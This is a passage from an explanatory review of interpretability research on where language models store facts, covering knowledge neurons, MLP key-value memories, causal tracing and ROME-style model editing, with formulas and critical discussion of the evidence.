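# Knowledge neurons, ROME and model editing as evidence for where language models store facts

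## Background: facts, MLP layers and three claims about storage

A language model is a program that takes in text and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", a large language model will usually continue with "Seattle". In one run of this prompt shown in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), "Seattle" gets a probability of 0.923. The prompt does not contain the answer and the model has no database to look it up in, so the answer must come from the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training. GPT-J, the model used for most of the experiments in that paper, has about 6 billion weights. The question is whether the answer comes from a particular few of them.

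Between 2021 and 2023, several research groups claimed that language models store individual facts in identifiable parts of the network. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, traced individual facts to a handful of neurons. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, traced them to weights in the middle layers, which their method, ROME, could edit to overwrite one fact at a time. Both groups tested their claims by changing the part they had identified and checking whether the model's answers changed too. Researchers disagree about whether a successful edit can show where a fact was stored.

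### Facts as triples

Research in this area usually represents a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object. The Seattle fact is (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). The format comes from knowledge bases such as Wikidata. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) used it to test language models. They wrote a template for each relation, such as "[S] was born in [O]", filled in the subject, left the object blank and checked how highly the model ranked the right word. They counted a model as knowing a fact if it could predict the missing object. BERT-large, a leading model of the time, had the right answer among its top ten guesses for 57.1% of a set of general questions. A knowledge base built with an extraction system trained for the task scored 63.5%.

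This is a weak sense of "know" because it concerns behaviour on one sentence. Petroni and colleagues found that rewording a template could raise or lower the score, so they treat their figures as a lower bound. The definition also leaves open whether anything inside the model corresponds to a triple. The researcher divides the fact into subject, relation and object, but the network may organize its information differently.

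### The parts of a transformer

The models in question are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 28 of them in GPT-J. Each token position has a residual stream, a running vector to which every layer adds its output; Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out this way of looking at the network. In the notation of Meng and colleagues, the stream at position *i* after layer *l* is

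$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where *a* is the output of the layer's attention and *m* the output of its MLP (short for multi-layer perceptron). After the last layer, the model computes its prediction from the stream at the final position.

Attention moves information between positions. In GPT-style models, which predict the next token, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. (BERT, which fills in blanks, can use positions on both sides.) Suppose a GPT-style model splits "The Space Needle" into the tokens "The", "Space", "Need" and "le". At "le", the last subject token, the model has access to the whole name but none of the words that follow, so what it computes there cannot depend on whether the prompt is about the city, the height or the architect. The result can affect the answer only if attention then carries it to "of", where the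 model makes its prediction.

The MLP layer processes every position separately. Leaving out constant terms, its formula is

$$m = W_{proj}\,\sigma(W_{fc}\,x)$$

Here *x* is the normalized residual stream at that position, including the attention output. The first matrix, $W_{fc}$, expands *x* from *d* entries to usually 4*d*. The nonlinearity σ sets negative entries to zero or close to it, and the second matrix, $W_{proj}$, maps the result back to *d* entries. Each of the 4*d* hidden units between the matrices is a neuron. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters (8*d*² per layer, compared with 4*d*² for attention), so they were an obvious place to look for stored information.

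### MLP layers as key-value memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed a way to read that formula. Write $k_i$ for the *i*-th row of the first matrix and $v_i$ for the *i*-th column of the second. The layer's output is then a sum over neurons:

$$m = \sum_i \sigma(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

Each neuron compares the input with its own $k_i$, and the closer the match, the more of its $v_i$ it adds to the stream. Geva and colleagues call $k_i$ a key and $v_i$ a value. The formula is the same as that of an older design, the neural memory, except that a neural memory scales the match scores to sum to one. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) traces this observation to Vaswani and colleagues, who introduced the transformer in 2017. Geva and colleagues added an analysis of what the memories of a trained model contain.

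Their model had 16 layers and 247 million parameters and was trained on WikiText-103, over 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text. They sampled ten of the 4,096 neurons in each layer and, for each one, found the 25 sentence openings in the training text that activated it most. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average, and 65% to 80% of these top openings fitted at least one pattern. In layers 1 to 9 the patterns were mostly shallow. For example, one neuron in layer 1 fired on text ending in "substitutes". In higher layers the patterns had more to do with meaning. One neuron in layer 13 fired on text ending in a range of times, and one in layer 16 fired on text about television shows.

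The other half of the proposal is that $v_i$ favours the words likely to follow the pattern. Geva and colleagues multiplied each $v_i$ by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final vector into word scores, and compared the top-scoring word with the word that came next in the neuron's strongest trigger text. In layers 1 to 10 the two almost never matched. From layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5%, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected from random guessing. Even among the 100 vectors with the most confident predictions, only 46 predicted the next word for at least one of their top 50 triggers.

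A layer's output also usually depends on many neurons together. A typical input activates between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68% of the examples the layer's top word was not the top word of any of its neurons. The exceptions often involved very short inputs or common words like "the" and "of".

None of these findings tests whether a neuron stores a fact. A neuron can fire on text about television shows without recording which network broadcast each one. The study was also observational, and did not switch neurons off to see how the model's output changed. Later papers sometimes credit it with more than it showed. Meng and colleagues describe it as having identified memories "of entities and information associated with that entity", which goes well beyond n-grams and topics. Researchers still interpret MLP layers as memories. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly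 as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares these memories with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break activations into readable features.

Meng and colleagues also use "key" and "value" differently. A key is the whole vector of neuron activations that enters the second matrix, and a value is the vector that the matrix returns for it. A fact can then be an association between two vectors, each spread over many units, so it need not belong to any one neuron. ROME and its successor MEMIT both use these definitions. Neither usage refers to the keys and values in attention.

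### Mediation, storage and editability

Dai and colleagues soon extended the view of MLP layers as memories from patterns to facts, hypothesizing that these layers store factual knowledge. Until then, researchers had tended to assume that facts were not stored in specific places. Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*, wrote that a transformer stores each fact "non-locally across a large number of weights", and De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, said much the same. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, later named the newer view the Knowledge Neuron Thesis and judged it an oversimplification at best.

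Part of the trouble is that "the fact is stored here" can mean at least three things.

A claim about where a fact is stored can be a claim about mediation, meaning that a certain internal state carries the information that leads to the right answer while the model runs on a prompt. Such states are activations, which last only for that run. Researchers test the claim by altering them during the run, as in causal tracing.

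It can be a claim about storage itself, that particular weights hold the fact. On this claim, training sets those weights before any prompt arrives, and they supply "Seattle" when the subject is the Space Needle.

A claim about storage can also mean that some change to particular weights would change the answer. This kind of editability doesn't establish what those weights did before the change.

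A layer's hidden state can mediate the model's answer even if that layer's weights don't store the fact. The residual stream at "le" in layer 15 contains everything that earlier layers wrote into it, so it may carry "Seattle" even though the weights responsible are in those earlier layers. A stored fact may also be hard to edit, because a model that held it in several layers might still answer "Seattle" after someone erased it from one of them.

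Changing a model's answer by editing a layer doesn't prove that the layer stored the fact, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream and one addition can outweigh another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that layers 12 to 16 together add 5 points to the score of "Seattle". If an edit at layer 6 ends up adding 9 points to "Paris", the model answers "Paris" even though the weights in layers 12 to 16 haven't changed. (Real layers react to what earlier layers write, so the sums are never this simple.) Hase and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in practice, with an edit in one layer overriding information that the model gathers in others. They summarize their view as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

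Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, describe a procedure that much of interpretability research follows, including ROME. Researchers use a heuristic to pick a candidate location, run the model on a set of inputs, collect its internal states, and edit those states at that location. If the behaviour changes as expected, they count that as evidence that the location is responsible. Wang and Veitch tested the procedure on truthful answering and attention heads rather than facts and MLP layers. Well-optimized edits at randomly chosen heads were often as effective as edits at the heads the heuristic had picked. A successful edit can therefore be very weak evidence that the location is responsible, unless someone also tests the best available edit somewhere else.

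Meng and colleagues edited at many combinations of layer and token and found that edits worked best around the places that causal tracing had picked out. They concluded that they had an understanding "not only of *where* factual associations are stored, but also *how*". This agreement between tracing and editing is stronger evidence than a successful edit at one place, but both sets of results were averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues argue that the test has to be made fact by fact, by checking whether an edit works better in the layers where tracing finds that particular fact.

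### What counts as a successful edit

The quality of the edit matters to the inference too. Suppose someone edits a model to hold (Space Needle, located in, Paris). This is a counterfactual edit, false on purpose, so that the model cannot succeed by relying on what it already knew. If it now produces "Paris" after one exact string of words and nowhere else, or produces "Paris" for every landmark on earth, it would be odd to say that the edit had changed a fact. Hence three criteria:

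- Efficacy: the edited prompt gives the new answer.
- Generalization: paraphrases of the prompt, such as "The Space Needle can be found in", give the new answer as well.
- Specificity: other facts stay as they were.

How specific an edit appears depends a good deal on which other facts one checks. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, illustrate specificity with an edit about the British prime minister and an unrelated question about Lionel Messi's team. Meng and colleagues found that such unrelated questions reveal little damage, because an edit is most likely to affect neighbouring subjects, which for the Space Needle are other things in Seattle. None of the three criteria covers whether the edited model now places the Space Needle in France.

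The names for these criteria vary between papers. Mitchell and colleagues use "reliability", "generality" and "locality". De Cao and colleagues use "reliability" for changing a fact without disturbing the rest, "consistency" for making the change hold across paraphrases, and "generality" for being able to edit a model that wasn't specially trained to be edited.

Later comparisons use three editing methods older than ROME as baselines. Constrained fine-tuning (Zhu et al.) trains the model further on only the changed facts and limits how much the weights can change. KnowledgeEditor (De Cao et al.) trains a separate network to predict the weight change for a given fact, constrained to leave the model's other predictions unchanged. MEND (Mitchell et al.) uses small networks to turn the ordinary fine-tuning gradient for one correction into a more local edit, and it works on models with more than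 10 billion parameters.

None of these methods depends on a theory of where facts are stored. Zhu and colleagues edited facts even though they thought storage was non-local. In BERT and similar models, they got better results from fine-tuning only the initial or final blocks than from fine-tuning the whole network. If this were taken as evidence of where facts are stored, it would suggest the two ends of the network, whereas the ROME results, which come from a different method and GPT-style models, would suggest the middle.

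## Knowledge neurons: finding and changing single units

Dai and colleagues made the narrowest claim about storage, that a few neurons out of tens of thousands express any given fact. They worked with BERT-base, which has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 in total. Each prompt was a fact with the answer left blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". They examined neurons only at the position of the blank, where BERT makes its prediction, whereas ROME edits at the last subject token.

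### The attribution score

The method gives each neuron a score for its contribution to the right answer. Suppose a researcher holds one neuron at some value *w* and lets the rest of the model run normally. Write $P_x(w)$ for the probability that the model then gives to the correct answer on prompt *x*, and $\bar w$ for the neuron's ordinary value on that prompt. The score is

$$\mathrm{Attr} = \bar w \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P_x(\alpha \bar w)}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

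As α goes from 0 to 1, the neuron rises from zero to its ordinary value, and the integral adds up how strongly the probability responds along the way. This technique, integrated gradients, has an advantage over taking the gradient once, at the neuron's ordinary value. If the model is already almost certain of "Dublin", a small nudge to any neuron hardly changes the probability, and a single gradient would miss neurons that did a lot to produce the certainty. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral with 20 steps:

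$$\mathrm{Attr} \approx \frac{\bar w}{20} \sum_{k=1}^{20} \frac{\partial P_x\left(\frac{k}{20}\bar w\right)}{\partial w}$$

The integral varies only one neuron, so by the fundamental theorem of calculus the exact score equals $P_x(\bar w) - P_x(0)$, which is the probability the correct answer loses when that neuron alone is set to zero. A high score means that the neuron matters on this prompt, but it doesn't show whether the neuron supplies "Dublin" or does something more general, such as favouring the names of cities.

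### How the method arrives at a handful of neurons

For each prompt, Dai and colleagues kept every neuron that scored above 20% of the highest score on that prompt. Some of these neurons might respond to grammar or to particular words, so they then filtered the neurons using paraphrases. They assumed that different wordings of a fact share the neurons that express the fact but not the neurons that respond to the wording. A neuron therefore had to pass the threshold on more than a certain percentage of a fact's paraphrases. The prompts came from ParaRel, a dataset of expert-written templates. After dropping relations with too few templates, they had 27,738 facts in 34 relations, with an average of between eight and nine templates per relation.

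The required percentage started at 70%. For each relation, the researchers then raised or lowered it in steps of 5 points until the average fact had between 2 and 5 neurons. The final average was 4.13. We can't infer from this average how many neurons BERT uses for a fact, because the procedure was set up to produce a number in that range. If a relation had averaged 40 neurons per fact, they would have raised the percentage until the average fell within the range.

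As a baseline, Dai and colleagues ran the same procedure with each neuron's raw activation as its score, which selected a similarly small set of 3.96 neurons per fact. With the attribution method, two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, and two facts with different relations shared 0.09. With the baseline, the averages were 2.85 and 1.92. The attribution method therefore finds neurons that are much more specific to a fact.

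Still, 1.23 out of about 4 is nearly a third. A neuron shared by the facts about Ireland's and France's capitals can't by itself determine which capital the model outputs, so it looks more like a neuron for the relation "capital of". Most of the neurons were in BERT's top layers, whereas Meng and colleagues later singled out the middle layers in GPT-style models.

### Switching the neurons off and turning them up

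When Dai and colleagues set a fact's knowledge neurons to zero, the probability of the correct answer fell by 29.03% on average. When they doubled the activations, it rose by 31.17%. Zeroing the baseline neurons lowered the probability by 1.47%, and doubling their activations lowered it by 1.27%.

The suppression result follows partly from how the neurons were chosen. A high score already means that switching off the neuron lowers the probability, so a fall was expected, though not its size. Doubling the neurons' activations is a better test because it takes them outside the range the score covers.

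These are relative changes in probability, so the model's answer can stay the same. If BERT gave "Dublin" a probability of 0.80 (an invented number), a 29% fall would leave it at 0.57, still more than all other words combined, and the model would still answer "Dublin". The result shows that the neurons contribute to the answer, but not that the model loses the fact without them. It also doesn't show that the contribution is specific to Dublin. A neuron that favours Irish cities would also raise the probability of "Cork", and Dai and colleagues measured only the correct answer's probability, not its lead over similar wrong answers.

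"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" also tests which texts activate the neurons, using sentences from Bing searches that were not among the ParaRel prompts. The knowledge neurons' average activation was 0.485 on sentences that contained both subject and object, with the object blanked out. It was 0.019 on sentences that contained the subject, with a random word blanked out, and −0.018 on random sentences. The baseline neurons were about equally active on all three (2.472, 2.312 and 2.244).

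This is good evidence that the neurons respond to something more than the subject's name. But the two groups of sentences also differ in which word is missing, which is the answer in one group and an arbitrary word in the other. The neurons might therefore be responding to a blank that a place name would fill. The paper's examples suggest that the relation matters too. The neurons for Ireland's capital were most active on sentences that call Dublin the capital, and much less active on one that calls it an "iconic destination".

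### Editing and erasing

To change a fact, Dai and colleagues took its knowledge neurons and dropped any that belonged to 10% or more of the other facts with the same relation. For each remaining neuron, they changed the vector $v_i$ that the neuron adds to the residual stream:

$$v_i \leftarrow v_i - t + 8t'$$

Here *t* and *t′* are the word embeddings of the old and new answers, the vectors that represent those words at the model's input. BERT also uses these vectors to score words at its output, so the edit pushes the output fairly directly towards the new word whenever the neuron is active.

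Dai and colleagues tested this edit, which subtracts the old answer's embedding and adds eight times the new one's, on ten facts per relation. Each new answer was chosen at random from the same type, such as another city. The model's top answer changed in only 48.5% of cases, and the new answer came top in 34.4%. The same edit to random neurons changed the top answer in 4.7% of cases and never produced the intended one. Meng and colleagues later found that the method did much worse than ROME on CounterFact, their benchmark of false facts.

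Random neurons are a weak control because a change to $v_i$ has no effect while neuron *i* is inactive, and most neurons in Geva and colleagues' model were inactive on a typical input. A better control would be neurons that were just as active on the prompt but had low attribution scores. Dai and colleagues could have used their baseline neurons for this, but they didn't use them in this experiment. The 34.4% result may therefore have occurred because the neurons held the old fact, or only because they were active at the right place and could carry a new word to the output.

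They also tried to erase whole relations. For each relation, they took the 20 neurons that appeared most often among its facts and set their $v_i$ to zero. They measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts the right word. A perplexity of 28 means the model does as badly as if it were choosing evenly among 28 words.

| Erased relation | Perplexity on that relation | Perplexity on other relations |
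|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 → 2,996 (+106.6%) | 120.3 → 121.6 (+1.1%) |
| Citizenship | 28.0 → 38.3 (+36.7%) | 143.6 → 149.5 (+4.2%) |
| Occupation | 2,279 → 5,202 (+128.2%) | 120.1 → 125.3 (+4.3%) |
| Work location | 58 → 140 (+141.2%) | 138.0 → 151.9 (+10.1%) |

The damage falls mostly on the intended relation, which is impressive for 20 neurons out of 36,864. But "erased" is too strong, because BERT was already very poor at birthplaces and occupations. On citizenship, where it was best, the typical probability of the right answer fell only from about 1 in 28 to about 1 in 38. Dai and colleagues called the edits a proof of concept, and noted that they had used only fill-in-the-blank sentences with one-word answers and had hardly studied how knowledge neurons interact.

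### Whether paraphrases share neurons

The paraphrase filter relies on the assumption that a fact has the same neurons however it is worded. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this on GPT-2, LLaMA2-7b and LLaMA3-8b. They found the neurons for each wording separately, then divided the number that appeared for at least two wordings by the number that appeared for any. They called a fact inconsistent if this consistency score fell below a fixed cut-off.

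Under Dai and colleagues' attribution method, 44% of facts were inconsistent in GPT-2, 60% in LLaMA2-7b and 84% in LLaMA3-8b. In LLaMA3-8b, 77% of facts were inconsistent under all three attribution methods tested. The inconsistent facts had an average score of 0.03 under Dai and colleagues' method, meaning that only about 3 in 100 of the neurons found for one wording of a fact were also found for another.

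The percentages depend on the cut-off, and the division into two kinds of fact is less clear than it sounds, since even the "consistent" facts in LLaMA3-8b had an average score of only 0.16. A low score could also come from noisy attribution, with each run selecting partly arbitrary neurons. Agreement among three methods doesn't rule this out, because all three are versions of integrated gradients and may share the same errors.

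The editing experiments are more convincing. Chen and colleagues zeroed the weights of the neurons they had found for one wording of a fact, then tested the model on that wording and on paraphrases. For inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8b, erasure scored 0.34 on the original wording and 0.04 on paraphrases. For consistent facts, the scores were 0.28 and 0.30. The neurons for inconsistent facts therefore mattered, but mainly for the wording used to find them. Erasing the neurons for every wording raised the paraphrase score to 0.40, but it also more than doubled the model's perplexity on ordinary text.

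They conclude that for many facts the neurons are associated with the query rather than the fact, which they call query localization. They also propose that attention selects which neurons respond. When they weakened the strongest attention scores on a prompt, the activations of that prompt's knowledge neurons fell, while those of other neurons changed little. Some effect is expected, since attention's output is part of the MLP neurons' input, but it means that someone who looks only at MLP neurons sees one stage of a longer process.

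Editing worked better when Chen and colleagues favored neurons whose scores were high on average and varied little between wordings. For inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8b, erasing these neurons scored 0.30 on paraphrases and raised perplexity by only 9%. So the wordings of an "inconsistent" fact share some useful neurons, even if most high-scoring neurons are specific to one wording.

### Back-ups, other languages and images

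Scoring neurons one at a time can miss neurons that substitute for each other. If either of two neurons can fully make up for the loss of the other, switching off just one changes nothing and both score zero. In *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) searched multilingual versions of BERT and GPT for pairs of a fact's knowledge neurons where suppressing either neuron alone did little but suppressing both substantially lowered the answer's probability. They called these degenerate knowledge neurons, using "degenerate" in the biological sense of different parts that can do the same work, and also found them in ordinary BERT and GPT-2.

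Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, extended the search from pairs to groups of any size. In GPT-2, suppressing some of a fact's groups lowered the probability by 9.32% on average, and suppressing all of them lowered it by 55.60%. They had selected groups that could express the fact on their own, so their method partly determined this pattern, much as Dai and colleagues' method partly determined the number of neurons. The result still shows that overlapping groups exist, and that suppressing a few neurons can have a small effect even when suppressing more has a large one. If any of several groups can express a fact, it is also harder to say where the fact is.

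In the 2023 study, Chen and colleagues also located the neurons for the same fact in English and Chinese and kept those that appeared in both. These language-independent neurons were mostly in the last one or two layers. The researchers suppressed and amplified them, then divided the effect on the fact by the effect on an unrelated fact. For Chinese facts in multilingual BERT, this ratio was 7.175 for the shared neurons and 2.292 for neurons located using English alone. Some neurons therefore affect a fact across languages, though many others depend on how the fact is worded within one language.

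The neurons appear in different layers depending on the architecture. Chen and colleagues found them mainly in the final layers of multilingual BERT, as Dai and colleagues had in ordinary BERT. In multilingual GPT, Chen and colleagues found them in early, middle and final layers.

In *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering*, Sato and Takagi (2025) looked for knowledge neurons in MiniGPT-4, which feeds image features into the language model Llama-2. They removed an object such as a bear from a photograph and picked out neurons whose activation changed at the image positions. They kept the ones that also scored highly on a measure combining activation and gradient. Then they added noise to these neurons and had the model write a caption.

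In one case, the model's caption replaced a brown bear with "a large, dark-haired man" standing on the same rocks. Across 90 images, the noise removed the target object from captions more effectively than noise in neurons chosen by two earlier methods, though one of those methods left other objects more intact. The "knowledge" in this experiment is the ability to recognize a bear in a picture rather than a fact triple, so the result is weak evidence about where a model stores facts such as the capital of Ireland.

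### Neurons for relations, names and common words

A knowledge neuron that doesn't hold a whole fact may still hold part of one. In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that respond to a relation regardless of the subject. In Llama-2, they ranked neurons for each of 12 relations by how well their activation separated prompts about that relation from prompts about others, and took the top 3,000. They counted 835,584 MLP neurons in the 7-billion-parameter model, including the outputs of all three matrices in each MLP layer.

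Switching off the 3,000 neurons lowered accuracy for most relations, even on subjects that had not been used to choose the neurons. Switching off 3,000 random neurons made little difference. The chosen neurons must therefore contribute to the relation in general. Yet accuracy fell to zero in only one case, the country of a landmark in the 13-billion-parameter model, so the models could still recall some facts for most relations. Some neurons also contributed to several relations, and switching off one relation's neurons sometimes improved accuracy on another. Liu and colleagues found most of the relation neurons in the middle layers.

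Some neurons with high attribution scores may not be about facts. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) applied integrated gradients to the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small on 20 factual prompts and took the 20 highest-ranked neurons for each. Eight neurons each appeared in at least 16 of the 20 lists, even though the answers were as unrelated as "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au". Many of the recurring neurons push the model towards common words like "the" and "and". Zeroing a prompt's top 20 neurons raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 8.0 percentage points. Balogh concludes that the method finds neurons that influence the answer rather than neurons that store the fact, and that these neurons adjust an answer that attention has already brought to the final layer.

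This is a reason for caution about the method more than a refutation of the original result. By Dai and colleagues' formula, a high positive score means that zeroing the neuron lowers the probability, so a rise in probability is odd. Perhaps the ranking counted influence in either direction, or perhaps 20 neurons behave differently together than one at a time. The experiment also covers only one layer of one small model, and Balogh leaves open whether the conclusion applies to BERT. In BERT, Dai and colleagues found almost no overlap between the neurons for facts with different relations. But Niu and colleagues used the same attribution method to find neurons for grammar, so the neurons it finds need not store facts.

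The best recent evidence for single units concerns the subjects of facts. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) reversed the usual search by keeping the subject fixed and varying what the prompt asked about it. For each of 200 well-known people, places and other entities, they looked for the neuron that activated most strongly and consistently at the last token of the name. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of these "entity cells" were in the first six layers.

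Multiplying the activation of Barack Obama's cell by −3 cut the model's recall of facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123 on a normalized scale, while recall about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 cells, 131 passed a test for this selective loss. Yona and colleagues then replaced the name in a question with "X" and activated the entity's cell at that position. On questions the model could answer with the name present, this brought the right answer back into the top five 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they activated another entity's cell.

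These effects are much larger and more selective than the 29% fall in BERT, but the interventions are also more forceful. Multiplying an activation by −3 does more than remove it, and the researchers chose the strength of activation separately for each entity. The other six models gave weaker results. Some cells may also respond to a word rather than an entity, since Troy and Helen of Troy share one. Most importantly, an entity cell seems to identify the subject of the prompt for later layers. It isn't a stored triple, and the birthplace or spouse could still come from elsewhere, so Yona and colleagues describe the cells as access points.

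Dai and colleagues' attribution method is still in use. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026), for example, applies it to find neurons for knowledge about social bias. But researchers now disagree about which units to study and how to score them. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) argues for replacing neurons with features of the kind that sparse autoencoders extract. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defends neurons but criticizes integrated gradients as noisy and computationally demanding. It uses a different gradient method, RelP, which replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear ones when computing the scores. On a test of subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons chosen with RelP reproduced nearly all of the behaviour, and RelP did better than integrated gradients in almost every comparison.

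Arora and colleagues also traced how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with high scores and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, in six groups such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". For five of the six groups, changing the group's strength changed the model's top answer. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for instance, the model named the capitals of other states. Changing a single neuron in layer 23 could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions. This is a stronger result than a shift in probability, but the neuron has this effect for many states, so it can't be where the model stores the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas.

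## Causal tracing: which internal states carry the fact

Dai and colleagues scored BERT's neurons one at a time, and only at the blank. Meng and colleagues wanted to compare every layer and token position in GPT-style models, so they worked with whole vectors, namely the residual stream, the MLP outputs and the attention outputs. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. Here the cause is the subject's name, the effect is the probability of the right answer, and the intermediate steps are the model's internal states.

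### Three runs of one prompt

Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". Causal tracing runs the model on it three times.

In the first run, called the clean run, the model processes the prompt as usual and the researcher saves every internal state. In the GPT-J example from Hase and colleagues, the model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.

In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embedding of each subject token before the first layer:

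$$h_i^{(0)} \leftarrow h_i^{(0)} + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, (3\sigma)^2 I)$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings, so the noise is three times as large as the ordinary variation between tokens. The rest of the prompt stays intact and still indicates that the answer is a city, but the model has little information about what is located there, and the probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.

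The restored run starts with the same noisy embeddings. At one layer and one token position, the researcher replaces the model's state with the one saved from the clean run, and the model then computes the rest as usual. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, the restored state must carry much of the information that the noise destroyed.

Write $P[o]$ for the probability of the correct answer in the clean run, $P_*[o]$ for its probability in the corrupted run, and $P_{*,\,\text{clean}\,h_i^{(l)}}[o]$ for its probability when the state at position *i* and layer *l* is restored. The total effect is how much the noise cost:

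$$\mathrm{TE} = P[o] - P_*[o]$$

The indirect effect of a state is how much of that loss the state wins back:

$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{*,\,\text{clean}\,h_i^{(l)}}[o] - P_*[o]$$

In the example, the total effect is 0.922. If restoring the state at "le" in layer 10 raised the probability of "Seattle" to 0.401 (an invented number), that state's indirect effect would be 0.400. Repeating the third run for every layer and position gives a map of indirect effects across the network for that prompt.

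A large indirect effect means that restoring the clean value of a state makes the correct answer more likely, even though the run started from a corrupted subject. The model may depend on other states too. Two states can both have large effects because one feeds into the other, so the effects of individual states don't add up to the total effect. Restoring the final-layer state at the last token always recovers the clean prediction in full, because the model computes its output from that state.

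### Two sites in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues averaged these maps over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. They let the model continue a text and kept the cases where it named the right answer before any other capitalized word. This is a fairly loose standard for knowing a fact, and the correct answer's average probability was only 27.0%. They drew the noise ten times per prompt, and it reduced that probability to 8.47%. The average total effect was 18.6 percentage points.

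Two regions had large indirect effects. One was the last layers at the final token, as expected, since the model is about to answer there. The other was the middle layers at the last subject token. Restoring a single residual-stream state at that token, at layer 15, raised the answer's probability by 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half the total effect. (In the paper's appendix, the probability after restoration is 15.0%, which would make the gain about 6.5 points.) In prompts that begin with the subject, this state can't depend on the question, so it must contain something about the subject that later layers can use.

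To separate the effects of the MLP layers from those of attention, Meng and colleagues restored only the MLP outputs or only the attention outputs. Restoring a single layer's output generally had a negligible effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time.

| What they restored | Where | Average indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| One residual-stream state | Last subject token, layer 15 | 8.7 points |
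| Ten MLP outputs | Last subject token, around layer 17 | 6.6 points |
| Ten attention outputs | Last subject token | 1.6 points |
| Ten attention outputs | Final token, around layer 32 | About 8 points |

So MLP layers account for most of the effect at the early site, and attention for most of it at the late site. Meng and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 Large, GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, although the effects peaked at different layers. In GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, attention in the first few layers also mattered at the last subject token.

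Some prompts differ from the average pattern. For a prompt about who makes Windows Media Player, the important state was at "Windows". For the location of Mitsubishi Electric it was at "Mitsubishi", and for the place where Madame de Montesson died it was at "Madame". In each case the early word is already a good clue to the answer. For other prompts, no state within the subject's name had much effect. In one of these, the model seemed to predict from the word "performing" that a person played the piano.

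### Freezing the MLP outputs

Restoring a clean state at layer 15 can't show which layers contribute to recovering the fact, so Meng and colleagues added a second intervention. They again restored a state at the last subject token, but froze the MLP outputs at that token to their values from the corrupted run. The clean state could still pass through the residual stream and attention, but the MLP layers at that token could no longer respond to it.

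In the lowest layers, the restored states lost their effect. These states identify the subject, but apparently they are of little use until MLP layers have processed them. States from higher layers kept most of their effect, so they already contained the information used in later steps. The change between the two must come from the MLP layers in between. Freezing attention instead produced no such transition.

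This is better evidence for the MLP layers' role than the comparison of 6.6 with 1.6 points, because it shows that the prediction depends on what those layers compute from the clean state. But a frozen MLP layer still adds the output it computed from the garbled name. That output may partly cancel the restored state, so some of the loss could come from interference.

The experiment also doesn't show what the middle layers add. They might add "Seattle" itself or the result of an earlier step, such as combining "Space", "Need" and "le" into the name of a particular tower. Yona and colleagues found entity cells that seem to identify a subject for later layers. These cells would be essential in a test like this without storing any of the subject's properties.

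### The localized factual association hypothesis

From these results Meng and colleagues proposed a mechanism. Each middle MLP layer receives an encoding of the subject and outputs properties of that subject that it memorized in training. These outputs accumulate in the residual stream at the last subject token. Attention in higher layers then copies the sum to the final token, where the model answers. They call this the localized factual association hypothesis, and it places the stored fact in three respects:

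- Module: the fact is in the MLP layers rather than in attention.
- Layer: it is in a range of middle layers.
- Token: the model retrieves it while processing the last token of the subject's name.

The hypothesis goes further than the tracing results because it is about weights, and tracing concerns only activations. Meng and colleagues therefore went on to edit the weights.

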